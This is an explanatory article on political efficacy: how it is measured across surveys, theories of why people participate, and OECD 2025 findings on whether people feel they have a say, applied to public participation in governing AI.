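# Political efficacy and public participation in governing advanced AI

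## What political efficacy is and how it is measured

Political efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it, and that government will respond to people like them. Political scientists have asked survey questions about it since 1952. They use the answers to explain why some people vote, protest or write to officials, and to gauge roughly how well a democracy is working. Political efficacy matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislatures, regulators, planning boards and the companies that build AI systems are now deciding how the technology develops and who controls it. Some of those decisions are open to public comment or a public vote, but people who think nobody would listen have little reason to take part.

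### One concept becomes several

Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller introduced the concept of political efficacy in *The Voter Decides* (1954), a study of the 1952 US presidential election. They defined it as the feeling that one person's political action "does have, or can have, an impact upon the political process", and that civic duties are therefore worth performing.

The survey questions had little basis in theory. According to Arzheimer's (2008) encyclopedia entry, *Political Efficacy*, the researchers chose them because they seemed interesting in the politics of the time. Respondents in 1952 agreed or disagreed with four statements: that public officials don't care much what people like them think, that voting is the only way they can have a say, that they have no say in what government does, and that politics sometimes seems too complicated for them to follow. Campbell's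 group expected people of higher social standing to feel more influential, and people who felt influential to take part more. Efficacy would then explain part of the turnout gap between social classes, and many later election studies supported this explanation.

But a person can find politics confusing and still think that officials listen, or understand politics and think that they don't. Robert Lane pointed out in 1959 that the statements mixed a view of oneself with a view of government. In 1974 George Balch showed that the two views were distinct in survey data, since answers about whether officials care and whether people have a say correlated with trust in government, while answers to the other two statements hardly did.

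Researchers distinguish internal efficacy, the belief that one is competent to understand and take part in politics, from external efficacy, the belief that government and its institutions respond to people like oneself. They disagreed for years about which survey statements measured which. *Alternative Measures of Political Efficacy* (Scotto, Xena and Reifler, 2021) reports that Balch took agreement with "People like me don't have any say about what the government does" as a sign of low external efficacy, while several researchers in the 1980s took it as a sign of low internal efficacy. The statement that voting is the only way to have a say was even harder to interpret, because someone who disagrees with it may think there are plenty of other ways, or may think that voting does not work either.

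Whether a survey question is classified as measuring internal or external efficacy can change a finding. *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust* (Shingles, 1987) describes two American surveys from the late 1960s, one showing higher internal efficacy among white respondents and the other among Black respondents. Shingles attributes the difference to the first survey's internal efficacy questions, which he argues actually measured external efficacy.

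Problems like this led to a pilot survey in 1987 with new questions. According to Craig, Niemi and Shingles (1988), in *1987 Pilot Study*, a memo to the election study's board, the questions were meant to measure five attitudes: internal efficacy, external efficacy toward the system's rules and toward the people in office, and trust in each of the two. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991), in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, found that four new questions on internal efficacy measured a single belief, distinct from both external efficacy and trust. External efficacy remained harder to measure, since a respondent may think that elections give people real power and also that the current officeholders ignore them.

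Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can change an outcome. Neither part of political efficacy covers it. The idea comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on confidence in one's own abilities. For example, a tenant may think that her own letter to the landlord would be useless but that a rent strike by the whole building would be certain to succeed. The standard political questions barely measure this belief. The phrase "people like me" prompts respondents to think of others in the same position, but not of those people organising.

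### Questions and scores

Most of the relevant question wording comes from three survey programmes. The American National Election Studies (ANES) interview US adults around elections. The European Social Survey (ESS) covers most of Europe, and its *ESS Round 8 Question Design Template* (2023) sets out the current questions and the reasons for them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, surveys trust in public institutions. *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) gives the questions from the OECD survey's 2025 wave.

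| Survey | Internal efficacy | External efficacy | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANES, 2020 | "How well do you understand the important political issues facing our country?" | "Public officials don't care much what people like me think" | Five labelled options |
| European Social Survey, from Round 8 | "how confident are you in your own ability to participate in politics?" | How much the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does" | Five labelled options, such as "not at all" to "a great deal" |
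| OECD, 2025 | Same as the European question | Nearly the same as the European question | 0 to 10 |

The American external item is worded as a complaint, so a respondent has to disagree with it to count as efficacious. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out will look less efficacious than they are. The European and OECD questions avoid this by asking "how much" or "how confident".

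Researchers summarize survey answers in different ways. According to EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures, they add up the answers to the four internal efficacy questions of 1988 to get a score between 0 and 16. The OECD instead reports the percentage of people whose answers fall in a given range. It counts answers from 6 to 10 as "confident" or "likely", and for some questions it labels 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as unlikely. By this method, 31% of people across its member countries were confident in 2025 that they had a say, and 52% were not.

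Suppose ten people answer 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Four of them chose 6 or more, the cutoff for being counted as confident, so the confident share is 40%. The mean is 5.2. If the two people at 5 each move up one point, the share rises to 60% but the mean only to 5.4. If instead the four lowest all rise to 5, the mean rises to 6.0 and the share stays at 40%. The confident share can therefore stay the same when the least confident people become much less pessimistic, or change a lot when a few people near the cutoff move slightly. The OECD average also weights countries equally, so Iceland counts for as much as Mexico despite its smaller population.

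Wording and scales also change. The Swiss *Social report 2016* (2016) records that in 2014 the European Social Survey had people answer the "have a say" question on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey later switched to five labelled options. *Public Offices Don't Care*, an online record of the American item, lists several changes to the statement and the permitted answers since 1952. Changes like these may explain some of the movement in a long trend line.

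### Trust, interest, knowledge and influence

People who think well of government tend to score high on both external efficacy and trust, so the two are easy to confuse. Shingles separates them using a distinction from the sociologist William Gamson, in which trust is the expectation that government will produce good results whether or not citizens act, and efficacy is the expectation that their actions will work. Citizens who trust government may therefore see no need to act, while distrust gives people a reason to act if they also think it might work.

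Ruth, an imagined survey respondent, is a retired electrical engineer who follows politics every day, so her interest is high. She would do well on the kind of test that *Measuring Political Knowledge* describes, which counts the political facts a person knows. She rates her ability to participate at 8 out of 10, which is high internal efficacy. When asked whether the system lets people like her have a say, she answers 2, which is low external efficacy. Yet she trusts her energy regulator because she considers its staff honest and competent. She thinks they will get most things right, but that her opinion will have no influence on what they do.

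Suppose Ruth once sent that regulator a comment on a draft rule, and an official changed a clause because of it, but nobody told her. She had influence but still feels she has none. The reverse also happens, when people leave a meeting sure that officials heard them, although the officials had already decided against them. Every survey item in the table measures what people believe, not whether they are right, so a government could raise the numbers by making people feel heard without giving them any more power.

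Self-rated competence can be wrong in the same way, since confident people may know little and well-informed people may be very aware of how much they do not know. This matters for a subject as technical as AI.

### Comparing countries

A Swiss respondent and a Latvian respondent who both answer 4 may not mean the same thing, most obviously because of translation. A French version that asks whether "citizens" can exercise "real influence" asks about a stronger influence than an English one that asks whether "people like you" can have "an influence", and it no longer asks about people like the respondent. The European Social Survey tries to limit such differences with notes on its answer labels. For example, "not at all able" to take an active role means having no chance of doing so.

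People also differ in what they expect from government. Those whose government has always ignored them may count a small courtesy as "some say", while those used to frequent referendums may feel cheated by anything less than a vote. People also use response scales differently. Scotto and colleagues surveyed Britain and the United States in 2012 and found that Americans were more likely to choose the ends of the scale.

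One remedy is to measure how each person uses the response scale, with a technique called anchoring vignettes. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in getting government to deal with issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The same people then rated five invented characters, all of whom lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks no one in government cares, and suffers in silence. The other three characters fall between them.

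The correction ranks each person's answer about themselves against that person's ratings of the characters. Two respondents who both answer "some say" can therefore end up far apart. If one gives Moses, who cannot vote, "no say at all", she ranks herself above him. If the other gives Moses "a lot of say", he ranks himself below Moses. With five characters ranked from lowest to highest, there are eleven possible positions: below the lowest, level with it, between it and the next, and so on to above the highest.

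The best-known use compared China and Mexico. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but after the correction, King and colleagues found the opposite. A published file of the data, *mexchn*, contains answers from 371 people in China and 551 in Mexico.

The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the characters, and that they all understand each story in the same way. The first assumption fails if someone who feels inferior demands more before crediting themselves with "a lot of say". The second fails if some respondents have elections in mind and others personal connections. The comparison between China and Mexico is also an extreme case. *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures* (Lin and Lee, 2023) found much less distortion when people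 in nine European countries placed themselves on a left–right scale. That was a different question, so it does not show that efficacy items are comparable within Europe, but the China–Mexico reversal cannot be used to estimate the error between, say, Denmark and the Netherlands.

The other remedy is to ask several questions about the same belief and test statistically whether people with equal underlying efficacy would give the same answers in each country. Carla Xena found in 2015 that the European Social Survey's efficacy questions from 2002 failed this test across Europe. Scotto and colleagues then tried ten of the newer American questions in Britain and the United States, which came close to passing. Because the scales were nearly equivalent, they could say that Britons really did score lower than Americans, by more than half a standard unit on both internal and external efficacy. The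 *Political Efficacy Short Scale (PESS)*, developed in Germany, passed a strict version of the test between Germany and the United Kingdom.

These successes involve pairs of fairly similar countries and sets of several questions. The test needs more than one question, so it can't be applied to the OECD's headline figure, which comes from a single question asked in more than thirty countries. Large gaps between countries probably reflect real differences, but a gap of three or four points between countries ranked next to each other may not. Comparisons between groups within one country are more reliable, because everyone answers the same wording in the same language.

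### Who decides about AI, and where the public can get in

Nearly all of these questions concern "the government" or "the political system". Decisions about AI are more scattered than that.

| Where | What it decides | Opening for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Laws on safety, liability, privacy and the use of AI | Elections, contact with representatives, hearings, and in some places ballot measures |
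| Regulators | Detailed rules and their enforcement | Public consultations and complaints |
| Local planning bodies | Permits for data centres, the buildings that house AI computers | Public meetings, written objections and appeals |
| Companies | Which systems to build, how they behave and when to release them | No general right to a say; pressure from customers, staff and shareholders, and any forum a company chooses to hold |
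| International bodies | Treaties, shared principles and technical standards | Mostly indirect, through national governments and accredited organisations |

A public consultation is an official invitation for anyone to comment on a proposed policy. A mini-public is any small group chosen by lottery to deliberate. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public of residents who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A government, a company or an international body can convene any of these, and usually keeps the final decision.

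A person could score high on the OECD's question and still consistently believe that a handful of companies will decide the future of AI regardless of what voters want. Surveys therefore need separate questions to measure efficacy over AI policy, the belief that people like oneself can influence public decisions about AI. This belief also differs from control over AI in one's own life. Someone who can turn off the chatbot on their phone may see no way to affect the law that governs it.

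## Theories of why people do or do not take part

How much a person's sense of efficacy affects whether they take part depends on what acting would cost them and what they stand to gain. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs treated voting as a calculation of this kind. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave it its best-known form, which fits any political act and not just voting. A person takes part if

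*pB* + *D* > *C*

where *p* is the chance they see of their own action making the difference, *B* is the benefit of getting the outcome they want, *D* is the satisfaction of acting whatever the outcome, and *C* is the cost in time, money and effort.

External efficacy and efficacy over AI policy are both mostly beliefs about *p*, the difference one more person makes. Someone who expects to be ignored will put *p* close to zero. Internal efficacy lowers *C*, because people who understand the subject need less time to write a useful comment. It also raises *p*, because a competent comment is more likely to change something. Collective efficacy is harder to place, because it concerns what a whole group can do rather than what one more person adds. *D* may also include some efficacy, since its satisfactions include affirming one's own efficacy, according to Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook*, part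 of an archive of graduate students' reading notes.

### A comment and an assembly seat

Ruth, the retired engineer who understands her energy regulator but expects to have no influence on it, is deciding whether to comment on another regulator's draft rule about AI. Writing a comment would take her three hours, and she values her time at 20 dollars an hour, so *C* is 60 dollars. She puts the chance that her comment changes the rule at 1 in 10,000, and she would not enjoy writing it, so *D* is zero. Commenting is worthwhile only if the change she wants is worth more than 600,000 dollars to her (60 × 10,000), and few rules matter that much to one person.

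Suppose the regulator also offers her a seat in a citizens' assembly on the same rule. The assembly takes 48 hours, sixteen times as long as the comment. That is 960 dollars of her time, but the organisers pay her 900 dollars, so the net cost is again 60 dollars. She thinks one member has a 1 in 200 chance of changing the result, so the change needs to be worth only 12,000 dollars to her for taking part to be worthwhile. Without the payment, it would need to be worth 192,000 dollars.

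These chances are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If Ruth learned that the regulator had rewritten its last rule because of a few letters, she might raise her estimate for a comment to 1 in 100, and the change would need to be worth only 6,000 dollars.

### Why so many people vote

The calculus of voting has trouble explaining why a large share of the electorate usually votes. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, consider an election with a million voters in which each of two candidates is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote. The chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 120,000. Even if the outcome is worth $10,000 to a voter, the expected benefit of voting is less than 10 cents, which hardly justifies the trip to the polling station.

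To explain why people vote, Riker and Ordeshook added a term, *D*, which includes the sense of having done one's duty. But if *D* can take any value, the theory can explain any level of turnout. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a later look back at their article, concedes that adding *D* raised the question of whether they had made rationality a tautology. Duty also doesn't explain why turnout rises in close elections, since the duty to vote is the same in a landslide.

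Edlin and colleagues instead expand *B* to include benefits to other people. In a larger electorate, a vote is less likely to be decisive, but more people gain from a good result, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate is worth 10 dollars to each citizen, and a third of the population votes. In the close election above, her vote then gives other people an expected 250 dollars in total, however large the country is. If she values a stranger's gain a tenth as much as her own, voting is worth 25 dollars to her.

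Some evidence suggests that people think this way. In a 2001 British survey that Edlin and colleagues cite, 25% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their family, while 66% thought it was a good way to get benefits for groups such as pensioners. Higher turnout in close elections is also consistent with this, although campaigns work harder when a race is close.

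However, the same reasoning predicts far too much participation when applied to Ruth's comment. If the AI rule affects 300 million people and she values their interests at a tenth of her own, the change she wants needs to be worth only 2 cents to each of them to justify commenting. Almost anyone with an opinion on AI should then comment, but very few people ever comment on a draft rule. Perhaps most people think the chance of changing anything is far below 1 in 10,000, or perhaps they never hear that a consultation is open and so never consider whether to comment.

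### Leaving it to others

Even people who care about others face the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign wins a rule that makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing. Each person can therefore leave the work to others, and if enough people do so, the campaign fails even though all of them wanted it to succeed.

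The free-rider problem is worse for large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a stricter rule would be worth 2 dollars each to 50 million people and would cost one company 50 million dollars. The public has twice as much at stake in total, but the company can easily justify hiring lawyers, while no member of the public can justify spending an afternoon on the issue. Olson thought that large groups overcome this problem mainly through coercion or by offering rewards that only contributors receive, such as a union's legal help. The payment to assembly members is a reward of this kind.

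Activists report motives other than the private rewards Olson describes. When Schlozman, Verba and Brady asked Americans in the 1990s what they got out of political activity, on average 29% mentioned material benefits, 30% social ones and 79% civic satisfactions, according to the Wikisum notes on their article. People like to describe their motives as noble, so the last figure is probably too high. But it is so far above the others that private rewards are unlikely to be the main reason these people were active. However, the survey covered only people who took part, and Olson's theory is mostly about why others don't.

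### Time, money, skills and being asked

Education and income predict participation well, but they don't by themselves explain why a graduate is more likely to write to an official. In *Beyond SES*, Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995) traced the link between socioeconomic status (SES) and participation to three resources: time, money and civic skills. By civic skills they meant the ability to communicate and organise, which people learn at school and, as adults, at work, in associations and in places of worship. Someone who has chaired a church committee, for example, knows how to run a meeting and speak at one, whatever the subject. They found that these resources had powerful effects on political activity.

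In the model summarized in the Wikisum notes, people stay out of politics because they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. Efficacy mainly affects the second of these, so a confident person may still be absent because they work two jobs or because no campaign or official has ever contacted them. The model also gives reason for caution about inferring from a correlation that efficacy causes participation, since a job that teaches people to write memos may give them both the confidence and the skill to take part.

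Responding to a consultation on a technical AI rule takes a lot of these resources. People have to find the document, understand it and write a reply in their own time, which favours those who do similar work for a living. An assembly that sends out invitations, pays its members and brings in experts to explain the subject makes up for several of these shortages. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) applies the model to AI in another way, using resources and political engagement to predict who would join public discussions that an AI system moderates.

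### Belief in the group

Research on protest puts more weight on what people think they can do together. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results on three predictors of collective action: a sense of injustice, belief in the group's efficacy, and identification with the group. Each had a medium-sized effect on its own. In the model based on these results, identification also strengthens the other two. A nurse who identifies with other nurses is more likely to be angry at a pay cut for nurses and to believe that together they can reverse it.

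A larger 2021 synthesis by Agostini and van Zomeren, summarised in *Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity*, drew on 1,235 effects and more than 123,000 participants. It confirmed the three predictors and added moral conviction as a fourth, with some differences between cultures.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Olson's argument. By his reasoning, if I am sure that my group will win, I have less reason to join, because I will get the benefit anyway. Yet people who believe their group can succeed are more willing to act. One explanation is that people who identify with a group ask "what should we do?" instead of "what difference do I make?". Another is that standing with one's group is satisfying in itself, which would again explain participation by *D*.

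According to *Social movements and collective behavior*, a 2023 review, people must both have confidence in their group and expect the political system to be receptive to its demands. Residents opposing a data centre, for example, may be confident that they can fill the town hall but doubt that the planning board will care. Also, unlike nurses, most of the people AI might harm do not think of themselves as one group, since they include illustrators, parents and perhaps everyone.

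### Fear with and without efficacy

None of these theories covers fear, which is a common reaction to AI. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages only sometimes lead people to protect themselves. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) says that people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them, and do nothing if they decide it isn't. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, kills many people and is cheap to test for, but the American public hardly responded to warnings about it because few people felt at risk.

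People who do feel threatened then judge whether they could carry out the recommended action (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy). If the answer to both is yes, they try to control the danger, for instance by wearing sunscreen. If not, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting whoever warned them. People with moderate efficacy act more as the threat grows, until it seems greater than their ability to deal with it, and then they give up.

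Witte sorted hazards by how much people dread them and how unfamiliar they are. She placed DNA technology and nuclear reactor accidents among those with high threat and low efficacy, and advanced AI seems to belong there too. She also counted angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear. A political scientist would count them as participation, so two studies of the same protest could reach opposite conclusions.

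Reviews of the experiments agree that fear appeals work better with efficacy, but disagree about their effect without it. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This is the right design for the question, but only six studies met the standard. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples and counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. Messages without a statement about efficacy had weaker effects but did not backfire. It seems fairly safe to conclude that fear works better with efficacy, but much less safe to conclude that fear without it makes people do less than they otherwise would.

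The two kinds of efficacy may not matter equally. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations when they said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no clear difference. About 80% of the messages concerned health, and the average effect in the eleven comparisons on environmental and social topics was close to zero. This seriously limits how far the findings apply to AI, because a vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas a comment on an AI rule works only if officials act on it, and then it protects everyone.

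Hart and Feldman (2016) adapted the model to politics in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*. They measured internal and external efficacy together with a third belief, that the resulting policy will work. In terms of the calculus, *p* is external efficacy multiplied by this third belief. If Ruth sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the AI rule and a 1 in 10 chance that the changed rule would do any good, her *p* is 1 in 10,000.

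In one study, about 1,200 Americans read invented news stories about climate change, designed to vary three beliefs about political efficacy, and another 200 or so read no story. People who held any of the three beliefs more strongly were more willing to act, but a single story rarely changed those beliefs. Telling people that citizens can take action raised their internal efficacy, and telling them that the government was not responding lowered their external efficacy. Telling them that the government does respond had no detectable effect. An earlier study by Hart and Feldman found that encouraging information increased hope but reduced fear, and that people with more of either feeling were more willing to act. Reassurance may therefore remove some of people's motivation to act by reducing their fear.

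### Rival predictions for AI

These theories all predict that growing concern over AI will increase participation among people who think they have some influence. They disagree about how it will affect participation among people who think they have none.

| Theory | What more concern does to people who feel powerless |
|---|---|
| Calculus of participation | Almost nothing, because a larger *B* multiplied by a *p* near zero is still near zero |
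| Extended parallel process model | They withdraw, by avoiding the subject or denying the risk |
| Protest research on injustice and moral conviction | Some still act, out of anger or principle |

Some researchers expect powerless people to turn to confrontation because they have nothing to lose. The 2025 paper *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’* disputes this, arguing that people who risk confrontation must think it will help their cause.

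An average across the whole population could hide these opposite effects. Suppose that 5% of people with little concern about AI comment on a rule, whether they feel influential or powerless. Among very concerned people, 11% of those who feel influential comment, compared with 2% of those who feel powerless. If these two groups are the same size, concern would appear to raise participation slightly, from 5% to 6.5%, even though it more than doubles participation among people who feel influential and cuts it by more than half among those who feel powerless.

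The most direct test would be an experiment with four groups. Half the participants would read something alarming about AI and half something neutral, and within each half some would also read about a real case in which public comments changed a rule. Everyone could then comment on an actual proposal, and the researchers would record who did. They would also record who avoided further reading about AI, to help distinguish people who did nothing out of fear from those who were indifferent.

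Surveys can help if they follow the same people over time, ideally from before some alarming event to well after it. A single poll can't show whether efficacy led people to act or the reverse. In the fear model, denial is one way people cope, so a single poll also can't show whether someone who says AI doesn't worry them never worried about it or was once so worried that they stopped thinking about it.

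## Cross-national surveys of whether people feel they have a say

In most democracies, most people doubt that the political system gives people like them a say. The broadest recent evidence comes from the OECD's trust survey, which in 2025 covered 76,927 adults in 33 member countries and in five that want to join: Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania. The United States did not take part. The survey asks the same questions about external and internal efficacy in every country. The 2025 survey was also the first to ask people which ways of influencing government they think are effective, and what keeps people like them from having a say.

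### Who answered

According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), most respondents answered online between September and November 2025. In most countries, they came from panels of people who had signed up to take market research surveys (full report, OECD 2026). The survey firm Ipsos used quotas to match the roughly 2,000 respondents in each country to the population by age, sex, education and region.

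Quotas can't correct for whatever makes someone join a survey panel. People who like giving their opinion probably sign more petitions and go to more meetings than other people, so the survey's participation figures are more likely to be too high than too low. The OECD warns that people also tend to overreport voting.

Five countries used their own methods to run the survey. Finland, for example, drew its sample from the census database, and interviewers in Mexico visited homes in towns and cities. These differences matter because two of the five, Mexico and Ireland, stand out in several of the results below.

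### A stable minority

Across the member countries, 31% of people were confident in 2025 that they had a say, and 40% were confident in their own ability to participate in politics. Switzerland, where citizens vote directly on national policy several times a year, was the only country where more than half (65%) felt they had a say. In the five candidate countries, the share ranged from 14% to 28%. Ireland, Mexico and Switzerland were the only countries where more than half were confident in their own ability. Some of Mexico's lead may come from its survey method, since people may give more confident answers to an interviewer at the door than they do online.

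Political efficacy hardly changed between 2021 and 2025 in the 19 countries with comparable data, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). The share of people who felt they had a say was 31% in 2021 and 2023, and 32% in 2025. The share who were confident in their own ability to participate in politics fell from 42% in 2021 to 40% in 2023 and was still 40% in 2025.

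Belief in one specific form of government responsiveness did rise. According to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 39% of people think their government would change a national policy if more than half the population clearly opposed it. In the 17 countries with data for all three years, this share rose by 3 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. It rose by more than 10 points in Iceland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Answers to the general question may be slower to change, or people may think that governments give way to majority opposition but don't listen much to individuals.

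Whether one's own side is in power also matters. Of people who voted for a governing party, or would have, 38% felt they had a say, compared with 25% of everyone else. The difference in confidence in one's own ability was smaller, 45% against 38%. This makes sense, because an election changes who governs but not how well people understand politics. A country's external efficacy can therefore rise or fall after an election for reasons unrelated to how open its institutions are.

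### Which channels people believe in and which they use

The OECD asked how much influence various actions can have on government "when taken by people like you". An action counted as having significant influence if it was likely to lead to policy changes or to serious consideration by decision makers, which is a fairly low standard.

| Activity | Think it has moderate or significant influence | Did it in the past year |
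|---|---|---|
| Voting in an election | 68% | 44% (79% voted in the last national election) |
| Volunteering for a cause | 47% | 13% |
| Running for or holding office | 45% | 2% |
| Signing or creating a petition | 43% | 23% |
| Striking | 43% | 5% |
| Taking part in a public consultation | 39% | 8% |
| Protesting | 37% | 9% |
| Contacting a politician or official | 35% | 10% |
| Attending a townhall meeting | 35% | 7% |
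| Boycotting products | 35% | 14% |
| Posting political content online | 32% | 15% |

Voting ranks far ahead of the other activities in both perceived influence and use. Among the other ten, perceived influence and use are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. Three times as many people post online as go on strike, even though people consider posting the least influential activity. A better explanation is that posting takes a minute, while striking means losing a day's pay. But the table compares activities, not people, so it doesn't show whether people who believe in consultations are more likely to answer them.

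At least 31% of people think consultations are influential but did not take part in one. Some of them had no chance to. When the OECD asked people why they had not taken part in each activity, a sizeable share said there had been nothing to take part in. Around 30% said they chose not to, which could reflect anything from contentment to exhaustion. They mentioned a lack of interest more often than others did, but less often said they knew too little about what government does or how to engage with it.

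Only 32% of people thought a government was likely to adopt the opinions expressed in a consultation. Participation was highest in Ireland (23%) and Mexico (20%), but both countries used their own survey methods.

### How voting can matter to people who feel they have no say

Although 68% of people think voting influences government, only 31% feel they have a say. In its press release, the OECD (2026) concluded that "voting alone is no longer sufficient for citizens to feel heard" and called for more genuine opportunities to participate. Ipsos (2025) noticed a similar tension in its own survey, where people said participation was unlikely to change things but remained very attached to voting.

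Part of the gap comes from how the OECD groups the answers. The 68% combines 40% who think voting has a significant influence and 28% who think it has a moderate one. The 31% leaves out everyone who chose the midpoint of the scale. If only "significant" counted, the gap would shrink from 37 percentage points to 9.

The European Social Survey helps show how much such choices matter, because it offers labelled answers to nearly the same question. Voxdash's *Political system allows people to have a say in what government does* (2022), a page on a site that compiles survey results, gives the answers from the survey's tenth round. About 29% of people answered "not at all", 33% "very little", 29% "some", 8% "a lot" and 1% "a great deal". The share who think people have a say is 38% if "some" is counted and 9% if it is not. Even 38% is far below 68%, so the grouping of answers probably does not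 explain the whole difference.

The two questions also measure different things. Ruth, the retired engineer, might think voting has a significant influence because elections decide who governs. She might still rate her say 2 out of 10 because elections don't decide what her energy regulator does the following spring. Being on the losing side of an election explains some of the gap, but not most of it, since only 38% of governing-party voters feel they have a say.

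Alternatively, people may think that votes have some influence but money has more. When asked whether their government would refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society, 32% of people thought it would and 41% thought it would not. If this is what people mean when they report having no say, stricter lobbying rules might help them more than another consultation.

In the claim that voting is no longer enough, the words "no longer" have the least support. The OECD first asked how influential people think each activity is in 2025, so nobody knows whether voting used to be enough, and the share of people who feel they have a say has been flat since 2021. At least 37% of people think voting is influential but aren't confident that they have a say, so for them voting isn't enough. Other channels may not make up the difference, because people rate all of them as less influential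 than voting.

The OECD provides the individual answers on request. Researchers could use them to check, for instance, whether people who took part in a consultation feel they have more of a say than similar people who didn't.

### What people think stands in their way

The OECD also showed people ten possible barriers to having a say and let them choose any number. The most common choice (40%) was that elected officials do not care what people like them want. It ranked first in every country except Iceland and Japan, and slight majorities chose it in Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and Mexico. Not knowing enough about how to engage with government (29%), a lack of opportunities to talk with officials (28%) and not knowing enough about what government does (27%) came next. Fewer people chose time (21%), money (19%), distance (18%) or a lack of organisations to work through (about 15%). About 13%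 saw no barriers.

The OECD concludes that unresponsive officials are a bigger obstacle than practical barriers. However, American surveys use almost the same statement about officials to measure low external efficacy, so someone who says that officials don't care is mostly restating that they have no say. The practical barriers are less common, but they explain more, and a government can address them directly.

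Women are more likely than men to think officials are indifferent (44% against 36%), and people on low incomes are more likely to think so than those on high incomes (43% against 35%). Low earners also mention a lack of time more often (22% against 16%). About one in five people with financial worries report that a lack of money limits their say, roughly twice the share among people without such worries. People with financial worries are also about 6 percentage points more likely to say they don't know enough about what government does or how to engage with it.

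Among highly educated people, 31% say they don't know enough about how to engage with policymaking, compared with 25% of the least educated. A plausible explanation is that highly educated people have thought about getting involved and found out how complicated it is. They seem unlikely to know less about it. Similarly, people who complain of too little information follow more news than average, and the OECD suggests they may have higher standards for being well informed. Publishing more of the same kind of material may not help either group much.

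### Why the trust gaps do not show cause

People who say officials don't care are 16 percentage points less likely to trust the national government than people who don't say so. For people who name a lack of opportunities to talk with officials, the gap is 3 points. The OECD infers that opportunities to engage "seem to matter less than the perception that policymakers care".

A simpler reason to expect this difference is that thinking officials don't care about people like you is already close to distrust, since the OECD defines trust as the belief that an institution will behave as one hopes. Someone who thinks there are too few chances to talk with officials, and wishes her representative held more meetings, can still be happy with the government.

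The comparison is also weak evidence of what would happen if a government created more opportunities to talk with officials. People who never look for such opportunities won't notice that there are none, so those who cite a lack of them may already be unusually engaged. And a meeting at which officials listened carefully might be what persuades people that officials care.

The 16-point gap also does not show that officials' apparent indifference causes distrust. People who already distrust the government may assume the worst about its motives, or something else, such as party loyalty, may cause both the distrust and the belief that officials don't care. On average, 54% of governing-party voters trust the government, compared with 28% of other people. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and that 30% of the first and 50% of the second say officials don't care. Then people who say so would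 be about 5 points less likely to trust the government, a third of the actual gap, even if the belief itself had no effect on trust.

Statistical controls can remove some of this, and they greatly shrink most of the survey's trust gaps. In the largest gap, 69% of people who feel they have a say trust the national government, compared with 22% of those who feel they don't. The OECD's model controls for age, sex, education, financial worries, party support, trust in others and answers to about two dozen other questions about government. With these controls, people who score one standard deviation higher on feeling they have a say are 3.1 percentage points more likely to trust the government.

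That figure is not directly comparable to the 47-point gap, which compares the top of the scale with the bottom and almost certainly overstates the effect. The model's estimate may well be too small, because one of the questions it holds constant is whether the government would adopt opinions from a consultation, which is itself part of having a say.

People who are confident in their own ability to participate trust the government more than people who are not, by a raw gap of 27 points, but the association disappears in the model. It seems that they trust the government more mainly because they also think better of how it works. If so, teaching people about politics without changing how officials respond probably would not raise trust, although it might still raise participation.

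The OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* cautions that none of these associations shows causation, and that trust and views of government probably influence each other.

### Other surveys and other regions

The OECD survey covers no African country, and only Japan and South Korea in Asia. Pew Research Center's *People Around the World Want Political Change* (2025) draws on a wider survey of 25 countries, conducted in early 2025, including Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia and the United States. In most of these countries, interviewers reached people by phone or in person, which avoids the problem of relying on online volunteers.

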